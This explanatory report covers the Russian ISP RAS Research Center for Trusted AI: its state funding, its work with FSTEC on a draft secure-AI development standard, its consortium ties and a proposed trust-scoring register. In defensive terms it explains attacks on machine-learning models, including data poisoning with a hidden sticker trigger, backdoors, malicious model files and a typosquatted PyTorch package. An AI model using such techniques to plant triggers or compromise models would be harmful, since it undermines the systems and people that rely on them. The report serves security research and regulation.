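# State and security-agency links of the ISP RAS Research Center for Trusted AI

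## What is the centre, and which ministries fund it?

The Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Moscow studies attacks on machine-learning systems and builds software to detect and prevent them. It opened in 2021 at the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), a state institute that works on compilers, operating systems and code analysis. Its founding grant came from the federal AI project, a government programme under the Ministry of Economic Development. In Russian policy, "trusted AI" means AI that meets security standards and does no harm to people, society or the state.

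Three other state bodies have dealings with the centre or its host: the digital ministry, the security regulator FSTEC and the Academy of Cryptography. None of them runs the grant competitions that fund the centre.

### The institute and the centre

The institute is much older than the centre, and several of the state ties people attribute to the centre belong to the institute. The academician V.P. Ivannikov founded the institute on 25 January 1994. According to its catalogue, ISP RAS (2024), *Сборник Технологий 2024* (Technology Collection 2024), it relies largely on project funding, which comes from Academy programmes, grants from state research funds, and contracts with the science ministry and with Russian and foreign companies. It opened a joint laboratory with Samsung in 2009 and others with Huawei in 2019. By 2024 more than 200 companies were using its tools for secure development,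 which covers practices such as threat modelling and code analysis that reduce vulnerabilities in software.

Three research centres now operate at the institute. One works on digital medicine. Another, created on FSTEC's initiative, looks for flaws in the Linux kernel and similar system software. The third, the trusted AI centre, is the one that belongs to the federal AI project. FSTEC also made the institute its competence centre for secure development in 2019, two years before the trusted AI centre was created.

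Arutyun Avetisyan directs the institute and, as of 2024, was also deputy president of the Academy of Sciences. His published lecture *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (Trusted Artificial Intelligence) (Avetisyan, 2024) dates the institute's search for secure-development tools to 2002. It says the institute added an AI centre because ordinary code analysis can check a machine-learning library but cannot fully check a trained model, whose important content is in numerical parameters rather than executable code. If somebody poisons the training data or plants a hidden trigger, a scan of the source code will miss it.

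Denis Turdakov is the first author of the paper that set out the centre's programme. His entry in the Russian mathematics database Math-Net.Ru, *Turdakov Denis Yur'evich*, lists him under the centre, the institute, Moscow State University and the Higher School of Economics (HSE). Vartan Padaryan's documented post is with the institute, where he was head of a laboratory when he gave the talk Padaryan (2025), *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* (Secure Development of AI Technologies). His work overlaps with the centre's. In May 2026 he, Turdakov and E.S. Sosnina jointly presented a draft national standard and the centre's list of planned tools.

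Math-Net.Ru's *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS* lists 162 persons, 293 authors and 548 publications. These figures come from a bibliographic database and probably include people who only signed papers with the centre, so the payroll could be much smaller. The programme paper also suggests this, since only ten of its twenty authors list the institute among their employers. The rest come from Moscow State University, Skoltech (a technical university near Moscow), HSE, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and institutes of the Academy.

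ISP RAS names most of the same organisations as academic partners and adds Innopolis University, Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod and the Academy's supercomputer centre. The industrial partners are the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab and three lesser-known firms, EC-Leasing, Interprokom and Technoprom. The catalogue also describes the centre as working "in cooperation with" the Ministry of Economic Development.

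### What the centre set out to do

The programme appeared in the Academy's journal *Doklady* in late 2022, as Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), *Доверенный искусственный интеллект*. The Russian text correctly gives the host as ISP RAS, but the English abstract, Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022), *Trusted artificial intelligence*, gives it as the "Institute for Systems Analysis", a different institute where two of the co-authors work.

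Turdakov and colleagues describe four lines of work:

- checking the source code of open machine-learning libraries and maintaining patched versions of them, the trusted frameworks;
- tools against threats specific to AI, which covers adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that make a model err), backdoors and malicious code hidden in models, and methods for explaining a model's decisions;
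- criteria and benchmarks for judging whether an applied system deserves trust;
- a cloud platform that puts all these tools in one place.

In some of their early work, the centre's staff demonstrated the threat by successfully attacking a system that outlines regions in X-ray images and models that predict a person's age from gene expression. The models and data came from Innopolis and Lobachevsky universities. The attacks were "white-box", the easiest kind for an attacker because the attacker knows the model's internals.

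Other results were mathematical. A Skoltech team used Chernoff–Cramér bounds, which limit how often a random quantity is far from its average, to estimate the probability that a model fails under attack. The estimate assumes that the attack comes from a particular, known distribution. A real attacker may not follow that distribution, so the guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" implies, though still more than most models come with. Another group studied optimisation when an adversary slightly corrupts the values the algorithm receives, and found a method that tolerates the largest possible error and needs the fewest evaluations.

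The benchmark work is based on the idea that a test of trustworthiness has to measure security and usefulness together, which also matters for any official definition of trust. Turdakov and colleagues observe that it is trivial to build a model nobody can fool if it doesn't have to be accurate or fast. For example, a model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust.

By autumn 2022 the centre had nine papers at top-tier conferences and seven in first-quartile journals, but the platform was still only a concept. ISP RAS reported a stable release in 2024. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026), *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* (Development of Secure Software Implementing AI Technologies), a talk from May 2026, includes a newer schedule. As of 13 May 2026 the centre had finished tests for evasion, privacy attacks and data poisoning, plus defences against evasion.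 Defences against the other two attacks and support for classifying text were due in the second quarter of 2026, and a test for inputs unlike the training data was planned for the third quarter. The schedule starts with "general architecture" in the third quarter of 2025, right after the centre won its second grant, which might mean the new money paid for a rebuild. Most of the threats on the schedule are the same as in 2022.

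### The four state bodies

The Ministry of Economic Development matters most for the centre's budget. It is an ordinary federal ministry and answers to the government. The federal AI project's founding document is the Government Commission on Digital Development's *Паспорт федерального проекта "Искусственный интеллект"* (2020), a "passport" in Russian administrative usage. It names a deputy economy minister, Oksana Tarasenko, as head of the project and one of the ministry's department directors as its administrator. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko is above them as curator.

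The Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the digital ministry) also answers to the government. The ministry's documented tie is to an AI security consortium that formed with its support in 2024.

The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) sets information-security requirements and certifies protective software. It sits under the Ministry of Defence and is one of the federal bodies whose work the president directs. FSTEC therefore has a different reporting line from the ministry that pays for the research.

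The Academy of Cryptography is a state research body with links to the security services. Despite its name, it is separate from the Russian Academy of Sciences. The passport assigns it a separate task of building a scientific base for protected AI in state information systems, which are among the systems subject to the strictest security rules in Russian law. The target was one study in 2021 and five in each of the next three years, with security requirements for AI systems as an output. The entry lists no ministry above the academy. It appears in the same chapter as the entry for the research centres, two items below it. The academy and the centres were therefore part of the same programme, but this is not evidence that they worked together.

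### How the money reaches the centre

The presidium of the government's digital commission attached the passport to its minutes of 27 August 2020. The project was to run from January 2021 to the end of 2024. It covered much more than research centres, including school courses, hackathons, AI in farming and 111 technical standards. It called for at least six centres, including ones for "strong" AI, the ethics of AI, and "trusted system software" in AI.

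In that last item, the government asked for something very close to the institute's speciality more than a year before the institute won a grant to do it. The passport doesn't show whether the state chose the topic and the institute followed, or officials wrote down a field in which they knew a strong candidate existed. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because the institute had been building such tools since 2002 and was already FSTEC's competence centre.

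The Government Commission on Digital Development set the six centres these combined targets for 2021–2024: 90 papers at top-tier conferences, 90 articles in first-quartile journals, 24 lecture courses or seminars, at least 30 doctoral students on staff each year, at least six supported AI frameworks a year from 2022, and at least six industrial partners. The targets for 2021 and 2022 added up to 24 conference papers and 24 journal articles, or four of each per centre if split evenly. The trusted AI centre exceeded that share, with nine conference papers and seven journal articles.

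Officials also wanted products. The competition opened on 15 July 2021, with the Analytical Center for the Government as operator. According to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021), the economy ministry's guidelines defined a centre's end product as software, or hardware with software, of high technological maturity. Vladislav Fedulov, a deputy economy minister, told Realnoe Vremya, in *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, that the ministry wanted solutions for businesses, "not a pile of papers". Every applicant had to bring an industrial partner, who would help decide what the centre worked on and pay for that part of the research. On paper, at least, the state did not set the agenda alone, because a company like Kaspersky Lab had a say in it from the start.

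Thirty-six organisations applied. In October 2021 a working group of 16 experts, chaired by Chernyshenko, picked six: Skoltech, MIPT, ISP RAS, Innopolis University, ITMO University and HSE. ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021) reports grants of up to 1 billion roubles each through 2024 but gives no separate figure for ISP RAS.

The institute's grant was probably close to 900 million roubles, though this is inferred from the totals and the actual agreement could differ. Kamalova reported in *Universities and organizations will receive grants to fund their AI research centers* that the rules capped funding for one organisation at 150.4 million roubles in 2021 and 250.6 million for later years. If the second figure is annual, four years at the cap come to about 902 million. Six such grants would total 5.41 billion, and the government had set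 aside 5.4 billion, so it seems to have budgeted the maximum for every winner.

Industry partners were also to contribute. ICT.Moscow reported total funding of 7 billion roubles, which leaves about 1.6 billion from the partners, equal to roughly 30% of the state's contribution. Realnoe Vremya reported that outside money made up a third of the 7 billion, which would be about 2.3 billion.

A second round followed, for centres in applied fields such as medicine, transport and smart cities. The institute won again in the third round, in 2025. By then the federal AI project had become part of a new national project, Data Economy, and a new agency at the Skolkovo Foundation managed the competition for the economy ministry. Seven of the 19 applications won. HSE's *AI Research Centre* lists the winners as HSE, Skoltech, MIPT, ISP RAS, Innopolis, ITMO and Moscow State University, so all six winners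 from 2021 won again.

The terms were the same for all winners. According to Skoltech (2025), each gets about 300.963 million roubles for 2025 and 375.338 million for 2026, and industrial partners must cover at least 30% of the budget every year. Before adjusting for inflation, the 2026 payment is 50% more than the old annual ceiling. Partners may give more than the minimum. ITMO reported a state grant of 676 million roubles and another 340 million from its partners, who therefore provided about a third of the total.

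The 2025 grants run only to the end of 2026. When Chernyshenko announced them, he mentioned a presidential goal of 450 top-tier conference papers by 2030 and a joint research programme that the economy and science ministries were drafting. Both suggest that the government meant to keep funding this kind of research, but neither commits money to any particular centre.

### Two official meanings of trust

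What the state is buying with this money depends on what "trusted" means, and Russia has two official definitions. GOST R 59276-2020, a national standard on ways of ensuring trust in AI systems, defines trust as confidence that a system can do its tasks with the required quality. Presidential Decree 124 of 15 February 2024, which revised the national AI strategy, defines trusted AI technologies as those that meet security standards, follow ethical principles, and do no damage to people or to the interests of society and the state.

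The standard is about performance, and whoever sets the required quality decides what counts. That can include security if the customer asks for it. A face-recognition system that identifies people accurately would pass, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose. The decree makes meeting security standards a separate condition, so someone has to write those standards and someone has to test systems against them. It also bars systems from harming the interests of parties who never bought or used them, including the state. Engineers can't measure "damage to the interests of the state" on a benchmark, so whoever interprets that part of the definition has a lot of discretion.

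When Turdakov and colleagues cited the 2020 standard in their programme, the decree was still more than a year away, and their work was already about attacks, backdoors and flawed code. The decree can't have caused that choice, though it later gave it presidential backing. Avetisyan now presents the decree as the reference point for what AI is, for instance in his conference slides, Avetisyan (2024), *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*. His own use of "trustworthiness" is narrower than that of either official text. In the 2024 lecture he treated security as one part of trustworthiness, but a footnote in his January 2025 slides, Avetisyan (2025), *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем* (System Programming and Technologies for Creating Trusted Systems), equates trustworthiness "in this context" with security.

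## How does its work with FSTEC turn research into certification requirements?

Avetisyan interprets trust narrowly, as security, which matches the institute's existing work for FSTEC. Since 2019 it has been the regulator's competence centre for secure development and for analysing the code of software that vendors submit for certification. Certification officially confirms, after laboratory tests, that a product meets FSTEC's security requirements.

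Secure development matters to certification because software keeps changing after FSTEC has approved it. In the conference talk *О сертификации процессов РБПО* (On Certifying Secure-Development Processes), Padaryan (2024) points out that certified software needs security updates like any other. FSTEC's Order 55 provides separately for developers who change a certified product and hold a certificate for their development procedures. To get that certificate, a developer has to show that its procedures meet the national standards on information protection. Padaryan's stated aim is to cut developers' costs and get updates to users sooner without making the software less secure. Whoever drafts a national standard on secure development therefore helps decide what companies must do.

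### The Linux kernel as a model

The institute's system-software security centre, which FSTEC initiated, coordinates checks of the open-source components that many Russian vendors build their products on, above all the Linux kernel. Otherwise, each vendor would have to check the same code separately.

The vendors now split the work. The centre maintains two versions of the kernel. It set up shared infrastructure in 2023, and by 2024 it had written methods for examining the kernel and ten other components, including OpenSSL, nginx and Python. Participants had reviewed more than 45,000 warnings from Svace, the institute's static analyser (a program that looks for errors in code without running it), and independent reviewers had rechecked over 17,500 of them. By 2024 the kernel's own maintainers had accepted more than 420 resulting fixes, and the maintainers of other components more than 120.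 The counts of accepted fixes are better evidence than most of what the institute publishes about itself, because the kernel's maintainers answer to neither the institute nor FSTEC.

The institute's 2024 catalogue lists more than 50 member organisations, but its foreword mentions more than 60 companies and universities and more than 500 fixes. These figures are compatible, since the catalogue names 52 companies and nine partner universities, and the larger number of fixes seems to include components other than the kernel. By January 2025 Avetisyan was reporting more than 70 participants, over 500 fixes in the kernel alone and more than 30 critical kernel vulnerabilities.

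Avetisyan's slides present the system-software centre and the trusted AI centre as examples of the same development approach, in which a research institute, companies and universities build on open code together. The approach doesn't fully carry over to AI. A fix to the Linux kernel helps everyone who uses it, but each trained model has its own data and parameters, so somebody has to repeat much of the checking for each one. Companies can still share machine-learning libraries, test tools and rules.

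### From research results to a draft standard

In an early 2024 lecture, Avetisyan conceded that attempts to set standards for developing trusted AI had not yet succeeded. In a February 2025 talk, Padaryan said that the centre's results "are synchronised with FSTEC" and help in preparing national standards. Avetisyan's slides from January and February 2025 contain the same sentence. None of these three sources identifies a particular result or standard.

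According to Padaryan's talk, FSTEC was updating and extending a group of five threats in its threat database, numbers 218 to 222, and describing how attackers could carry them out. It also wanted to adapt GOST R 56939-2024, the general standard on secure development, to AI by adding requirements to existing processes and creating new processes for managing training data, training models and testing them.

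According to Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, the institute wrote the draft standard within TC 362, FSTEC's standards committee on information protection. Its title translates as "Information protection. Development of secure software implementing artificial intelligence technologies". The draft is formally the institute's work, not the centre's, but the institute presented it together with the centre's tools, so the centre's research very probably contributed to it.

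ISP RAS had worked closely with FSTEC on standards before. A 2024 draft standard on systems with built-in information security lists FSTEC, FSTEC's research institute, Kaspersky Lab and ISP RAS as joint developers.

The AI draft regulates only how developers build software, not the rest of an AI system's life cycle. It defines "software implementing AI" as the model's parameters plus the programs that run the model, connect it to other software or extend what it can do. These programs include guardrails (filters on a model's behaviour), document search, calls to outside tools, and AI agents. Training software counts as part of the product only if the developer intends customers to train the model themselves. When it doesn't count, the developer still has to meet the requirements for secure training.

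A program that uses AI for only some of its functions stays under GOST R 56939-2024, but its developers must still consider the AI requirements when they design the architecture, model threats and test the program. Otherwise, a company could avoid the new rules by treating the model as somebody else's component.

Most of the draft adds to processes in the general standard. Under process 5.3, on requirements, developers must set separate security requirements for the model and plan for continuous monitoring once it is in use. The draft adds known AI vulnerabilities and attack scenarios to process 5.7, on threat modelling. It also adds simulated attacks and a check of the model's quality to process 5.19, on non-functional testing.

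Two processes are specific to AI:

- Process 5.26 covers datasets. Developers must protect the places where they store and process data, analyse each dataset with suitable tools, have more than one person label the same items, and write rules for managing the data.
- Process 5.27 covers training. Developers must secure the training environment, use trusted frameworks and other special tools, apply protective measures during training, and set procedures and metrics for its quality.

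By May 2026 one developer had tried out the draft. Padaryan and colleagues listed its adoption that year among their "optimistic" plans. No later status is documented, so it is unclear whether Rosstandart, which approves national standards, has adopted it. The institute and FSTEC are still in close contact. CNews reported on 1 December 2026 that the institute had invited Vitaly Lyutikov, FSTEC's first deputy director, to the plenary session on cybersecurity at its conference on 9–11 December.

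### An image classifier under the draft

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts photographs of machine parts into sound and defective. The tools below come from the May 2026 talk and from a list of good practice in Padaryan's May 2025 talk, given for a consortium working group that the institute leads. The May 2026 talk describes the necessary tools by function, so other products could also serve.

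1. **Requirements and threats (5.3 and 5.7).** The company decides, for example, how much accuracy the model may lose under attack, and lists who might want to fool it. This is mostly work for people, and the talks name no special tool for it.
2. **Data (5.26).** Two people label the same photographs, and software looks for wrong labels, gaps and anomalies. It also looks for poisoning. An attacker might have added pictures of defective parts with a small sticker in the corner, all labelled "sound", so that the model learns to pass anything with that sticker. The institute offers Colba, a system for building datasets, and the centre's platform filters suspicious data.
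3. **Training (5.27).** The company trains on secured machines with TrustTorch, the centre's checked version of PyTorch. It saves the model in a safe format such as SafeTensors, which holds only data, because the older pickle format can run hidden code when someone opens the file. If the photographs are confidential, it can add differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit what the model reveals about any one picture. In 2025 Padaryan recommended Opacus, an outside library, for this. The 2026 talk lists differential privacy among the platform's own tools.
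4. **Testing (5.19).** Testers alter photographs slightly to see whether the model changes its answer, try to extract information about the training data, and measure how vulnerable the model is to poisoning. The centre's platform now has a test for each. In May 2025 Padaryan was still using RobustBench, a public benchmark, as a temporary substitute for the first.
5. **Operation.** Because process 5.3 requires monitoring, the company watches for drift, such as a new camera that makes every part look darker. The platform includes a data-monitoring tool.

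Testing for poisoning doesn't remove the poison, and on 13 May 2026 the centre was further ahead with tests than with defences:

| Threat | Test | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (altered inputs) | Finished, scheduled for Q3 2025 | Finished, scheduled for Q1 2026 |
| Attacks on privacy | Finished, scheduled for Q4 2025 | Planned for Q2 2026 |
| Data poisoning | Finished, scheduled for Q4 2025 | Planned for Q2 2026 |
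| Inputs unlike the training data | Planned for Q3 2026 | None on the schedule |

So in May 2026 the company in this example could have used the platform to learn that its model was vulnerable to poisoning, but to fix the vulnerability it would have had to use another tool or retrain the model on a cleaner dataset.

An image classifier is also the easiest case for the centre, because its platform supported image classification first and added object detection and video later. The schedule has no entry for generative models or agents, although the draft standard covers both. The institute tests language models with a separate system, GRACE-LLM, which it built with the presidential academy RANEPA.

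The institute's product lists also call for some caution. Its 2024 catalogue includes defences against adversarial attacks and tools for detecting data drift in a stable version of the platform, but Padaryan's list from May 2025 has both among 15 entries for which the institute was still developing a tool. The team most likely had research prototypes and was turning them into products, but a customer would not have known that from the catalogue.

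### FSTEC's own rules for AI

While the standard was still a draft, FSTEC issued binding AI rules. The most important is Order 117 of 11 April 2025. According to ibtrans.ru (2026), it took effect on 1 March 2026, replaced an order from 2013, and applies to state information systems and to other systems of state bodies, state enterprises and state institutions. Korotkova and Selifanov (2026), of Novosibirsk State Technical University, compared the two orders and found that the new one regulates more systems and adds categories of protective measures.

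Two points of the order concern AI directly. Basharin, a manager at the security company Swordfish Security, summarises them in the talk *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* (Methodology for Testing the Security of AI Systems, 2026). Point 60 requires protection for data, models, parameters and processes. Point 61 covers statistical criteria and how to respond when a model gives unreliable answers. Point 61 goes beyond ordinary information security, because a model can give a wrong answer when nobody has attacked it.

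FSTEC then set out the measures in a methodological document, which it approved on 12 April 2026. According to Lidings' *FSTEC Details Security Measures* (2026), a law firm's note on the February draft, organisations should use the document when they build and run systems and when they have them certified against security requirements. The document also covers significant parts of critical infrastructure. Basharin identifies point 3.18 as the one on AI.

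The threat database also now has much more detailed material on AI. It covers models, training datasets, document-search systems and LoRA adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), along with attacks such as tampering with an agent's settings. www1.ru (2025) reported in December 2025 that FSTEC had included AI risks "for the first time", but that can't be quite right, since Padaryan had described FSTEC's work on AI threats already in the database ten months earlier. Organisations with a legal duty to protect their systems must use the database. In September 2026 FSTEC confirmed to Rossiyskaya Gazeta that AI threats have their own section.

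Personal data is the newest and least settled area. On 24 July 2026 FSTEC published a draft order that would cover every information system that processes personal data. CNews reported that the order included protection for data in AI systems, and that operators would choose measures from one of three basic sets, adapt them to their systems and check that they work. The register of operators had more than 2.6 million entries at the time. The order was due to take effect on 1 September 2026, but it is unclear whether it did.

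None of these accounts describes the trusted AI centre helping to write FSTEC's rules. The centre may have influenced them, since its results are "synchronised" with FSTEC and its host institute advises the regulator. FSTEC's database and the centre's programme both cover poisoned data, flawed frameworks and tampered models, but AI security specialists everywhere study those threats, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The draft GOST R is the only one of these documents clearly traceable to the institute.

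### One institute in several roles

The institute drafts requirements, sells tools that help companies meet them, and advises the body that certifies the results. The clearest example of this problem is Process 5.27, which calls for trusted frameworks. The May 2026 talk lists two of the centre's own products, TrustFlow and TrustTorch, under that same name. The problem extends beyond AI, since national standards from 2024 cover safe compilers and static analysis, and the institute has a product for each.

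According to its catalogue, the institute keeps the exclusive rights to its tools and has customers pay directly for further research and development instead of collecting royalties. A stricter standard could therefore bring in research contracts as well as users. The institute also offers some verification tools to the laboratories that test security products. It has applied for certification itself, and in 2024 FSTEC certified its cloud environment, Asperitas, at the fourth level of trust. Avetisyan's slides mention the certificate but not the laboratory that did the testing.

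There are limits on what the institute could do with this position. It doesn't issue the certificates and can't adopt a national standard by itself. Companies also have alternatives, and Basharin lists open-source and commercial tools for data control, adversarial testing and monitoring, none of them from the institute. (Basharin also leads the consortium's group on testing while working for a security company, so mixed roles are common in this field.) Padaryan's own 2025 list relied heavily on foreign open-source tools, though the plan was to replace them gradually with trusted versions.

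Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov argue that rules and tools should develop together because regulation has to rest on what technology can do. They add that people already ignore proposals for self-regulation and other initiatives that lack clear criteria and tools for checking compliance. This is a good argument, because if nobody can test for a poisoned dataset, a rule against poisoned datasets leads to paperwork and inspectors can't tell careful companies from careless ones.

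That is an argument for having tools, but it doesn't require the same institute to write the rule and supply the tool. Having one institute do both has advantages, especially in a country with few specialists, because the people writing the requirement know what a test can detect. It also tempts the institute to require whatever its tools happen to measure. The draft doesn't look like a simple case of that, since it covers agents and generative models that the centre's main schedule leaves out.

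How much process 5.27 benefits the institute depends on how the final standard defines a trusted framework. If any company can qualify by checking and patching PyTorch under published rules, the institute has a head start, but competitors can catch up. Padaryan's 2025 talk suggests this outcome, because it presents a method other developers can use to make new trusted frameworks. If the definition instead requires the institute's approval, or a place on a list that in practice contains only its products, process 5.27 would give the institute a near-monopoly.

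## What does it do with the Academy of Cryptography and the digital ministry?

The Academy of Cryptography and the digital ministry deal with the institute mainly through the Consortium for Research on the Security of AI Technologies, whereas FSTEC deals with it directly. According to Avetisyan's slides from February 2025, the consortium began in 2024 with the ministry's support. The Academy, the National Technology Centre for Digital Cryptography (NTC) and ISP RAS founded it, and companies and universities joined later. The institute holds the seat in the consortium, and the centre has no seat of its own.

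The members work out which threats AI systems face, how developers should build and test systems to withstand them, and which rules to propose to the government. They give priority to AI in state information systems and critical infrastructure.

The NTC is a non-profit that the Russian state founded to study information technology security, develop Russian cryptographic products and test products for other developers. According to Alexander Shoitov's 2023 talk *Криптография и технологическая независимость* (Cryptography and Technological Independence), the state founded it partly because government customers often didn't know how to formulate security requirements and certification took too long. The consortium has taken on much the same problems for AI.

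### Shoitov's two posts

Shoitov, who heads the Academy, presented the consortium's work for the digital ministry in May 2025. Kommersant reported on 22 October 2026, citing the news outlet RBC, that Lieutenant General Shoitov had been the Academy's president since 2017 and deputy digital minister for cybersecurity from April 2021 to May 2026. His title slide from 2023 lists both posts.

Reports conflict on whether and when he left the ministry. Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted him as deputy minister on 27 July 2026, two months after the date Kommersant gave for his departure, and Vesti described him as still in office in October. The candidate to replace him was Konstantin Drobadenko, who heads a directorate in the information-protection centre of the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service. As of 22 October nobody had made a final decision. The security expert Alexei Lukatsky noted that both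 men had served in the FSB and knew cryptography, which he thought would preserve continuity.

When the consortium was founded, Shoitov both headed the Academy and supervised the digital ministry's information-security policy. The ministry's support and the Academy's membership therefore shouldn't count as two independent endorsements. Shoitov had no documented authority over the centre, whose grants come through the economy ministry.

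That could change if his other plan, a single national programme of cybersecurity research, goes ahead. In the July 2026 interview he said the programme was in preparation and specific proposals would be ready by the new year. He had announced earlier that it would include protecting AI. Nobody has said publicly whether the centre would take part.

### The Academy's own AI research

The Academy was working on AI before the consortium existed. By the end of 2021 it had finished 16 cryptography studies under the federal project "Information Security", including one on cryptographic mechanisms and protocols for systems that use AI. That year it also began its separate task under the federal AI project, on the scientific base for protected AI in state information systems. Avetisyan's slide on the AI project also lists cryptographic methods for protecting AI and data anonymisation, which both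 sound more like the Academy's field than the centre's.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading an AI system's training data or copying its model's parameters, and a digital signature shows that nobody has swapped the model file since its developer signed it. Neither shows whether the developer trained the model on poisoned data. The centre's tools look for that kind of flaw, so its work complements the Academy's, at least in theory.

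The main known product of the Academy's line of work is a set of "proposals for draft requirements" from 2024 on the security of information systems that use AI. According to Shoitov's May 2025 slides, *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* (The Security of Artificial Intelligence), the Academy sent them to the federal bodies and organisations concerned. The proposals are advisory, and Shoitov didn't name the recipients or describe the contents. FSTEC is an obvious candidate, and it issued Order 117, with its two points on AI, in April 2025. The timing is consistent with a link, but no public source connects the order to the proposals.

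### What the working groups do

The consortium has at least four working groups. Group 1 prepares proposals for laws and regulations. Alexei Sidoryuk, who works for the security company Positive Technologies, lists its tasks in *Рабочая группа №1 по подготовке предложений в нормативные правовые акты* (Working Group No. 1 on Preparing Proposals for Regulations). They include approving the other groups' material and agreeing a plan with the regulators. Group 2 handles testing, and group 3 a planned state register of trusted AI.

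Padaryan of the institute chairs Group 4, which covers secure development. In February 2025 the group had seven members, including the digital ministry and the NTC. By 20 May Padaryan listed 23, among them the Academy, the bank VTB and several universities. The institute and the Academy therefore belong to the same technical group as well as the same consortium, although the membership list doesn't show how much work each does.

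The group's plan for 2025 ranged from a survey of existing practice to a working "MLSecOps pipeline", software that automatically runs security checks at each stage of building a model.

| Planned for 2025 | Step | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February | Settle membership and roles | Group formed, with 23 members by May |
| March–April | Study practice in Russia and abroad, and write a first summary | Padaryan presented the summary in May |
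| June | Choose tools and estimate the computing power they need | None known |
| July–August | Choose software and try out the pipeline at the institute | None known |
| October–November | Improve the pipeline, draft guidelines and design a training course | None known |
| December | Install the pipeline on group 2's test stands and train the operators | None known |

Some of the later steps may have happened without an announcement. The draft GOST R covers much of what the guidelines were meant to cover, but when Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov presented it in May 2026, they did not report a pipeline running on the consortium's test stands.

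In his May 2025 talk, Padaryan presented the centre's platform as part of the groundwork the institute brought to the group, and described the platform's core as the institute's own MLSecOps system. The group probably meant to adapt that platform for its pipeline instead of writing one from scratch. The pipeline was expected to test AI "in the interests of" the register, so the centre's software could have been used to check products for a state list.

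### The threat matrix and the regional pilots

According to Shoitov's slides, the consortium is using the Academy's materials to develop a threat matrix for critical infrastructure and state information systems. A threat matrix lists the ways an attacker could harm a system and the defences against each. This is the clearest documented case of the Academy's research contributing to joint work with the institute.

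The full matrix isn't public, but related lists give an idea of it. The security company Gazinformservice, a consortium member, produced a matrix of 61 threats and 141 available solutions for developers of software with machine-learning models. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, had its own model of 70 threats. Sidoryuk's version sorts threats by stage, such as tampering with labels during data markup, planting a backdoor during training, or exploiting a flawed component in the finished software. One of his real examples is a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch. The installer picked the malicious package, which then stole data from the developer's machine.

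All these lists need to be consistent with FSTEC's mandatory threat database. Sidoryuk listed FSTEC's approval of the consortium's threat model under "next steps", and it isn't known whether FSTEC approved it.

In 2025 the consortium began trying out its matrix on systems in three regions:

- Novosibirsk offered a voice self-service system that recognises speech.
- Sakhalin offered a system that recognises objects in video.
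- Tatarstan offered two, one that analyses photographs of farmland and a generative model called GosPrompt.

Moscow, Moscow Region and Nizhny Novgorod Region were also working with the consortium, but not as pilots.

A region signs a contract and a non-disclosure agreement, then fills in a questionnaire about its AI systems. The consortium uses the answers to draw up a list of likely weaknesses and a threat model. The region then hands the system over to a testing ground or gives the testers access to it. If they find a threat with no known remedy, the consortium is supposed to develop and test one. At the end, the region gets recommendations, which it and the consortium adapt to the system in actual use. The consortium also drafts documents for moving state and municipal systems to trusted AI, and models how the protective measures would affect quality, deadlines and cost.

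No results from the pilots are publicly known. The non-disclosure agreements may be one reason, since a region is unlikely to want to publish the weaknesses of a system it still uses. It is unclear whether anyone used the centre's tools. The platform might have suited the farmland photographs, but not the speech system or GosPrompt.

### The register and a proposed way of scoring

The register is meant to help state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure find AI components that have already been checked. Andrei Chechulin of the St Petersburg Federal Research Center of the Russian Academy of Sciences, another consortium member, described a possible version in *От угроз к доверию* (From Threats to Trust, 2025). It would be a state information system listing datasets, models and software such as libraries and frameworks. It would also keep a database of threats and test models on a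 cyber range, an isolated copy of real operating conditions. The centre's trusted frameworks would be natural candidates for the software list.

Chechulin proposed scores rather than a single pass mark, because a chatbot and a power station need different levels of trust. There is no sign that the ministry adopted his proposal.

Each dataset, model and piece of software gets marks from 0 to 2 on five or six criteria, and its score is the weighted average. Take a model with these marks:

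| Criterion | Mark | Meaning of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 2 | Good record, with audits, certificates and licences |
| Access to code and structure | 2 | Full documentation and open code |
| Functional correctness | 1 | Passed a check on an automated testing ground |
| Compliance with regulations | 0 | Clearly breaks them, or nobody has checked |
| Resistance to attack | 1 | Passed a check on an automated testing ground |
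| Reliability | 1 | Passed a check on an automated testing ground |

With equal weights, the model scores (2 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 1.17 out of 2.

The score for a whole system is 3 × (w₁D + w₂M + w₃S), where D, M and S are the scores of its least trusted dataset, model and piece of software, and the three weights add up to 1. If the weights are equal, this is the sum of the three scores. With data at 1.4, the model at 1.17 and software at 1.6, the system scores about 4.17 out of 6.

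Taking the lowest score of each kind is sensible, because a developer can't hide one bad dataset among nine good ones. But averaging the criteria lets good scores on some hide a bad score on another. The model in this example may be breaking the law, and the system still scores in the 4 to 6 range, which Chechulin calls "high" trust and describes as having passed independent tests and an audit. He is more cautious in a separate table of uses, where he allows level 4 only for non-critical tasks, such as assistants for office documents.

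The scores also depend on the weights, which Chechulin did not set. If compliance and resistance to attack each counted for 30% of the model's score and the other four criteria for 10% each, the model's score would drop to 0.9 and the system's to 3.9, one band lower. A minimum mark for compliance would be a simpler fix.

A model scores 0 for testing if only its developer has checked it, and 1, the middle mark, if it has been tested on an automated testing ground. The top mark requires testing by a testing laboratory or a certification body. Under this scheme, the institute's pipeline could earn a model the middle mark but not the top one.

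The top score of 6, meant for autopilots, medical diagnosis, defence systems and the control of critical infrastructure, requires a 2 on every weighted criterion, including fully open code. Few defence ministries would agree to publish their code, so the scheme would need an exception for some of the systems it places at this level.

### Where the plans stood in late 2026

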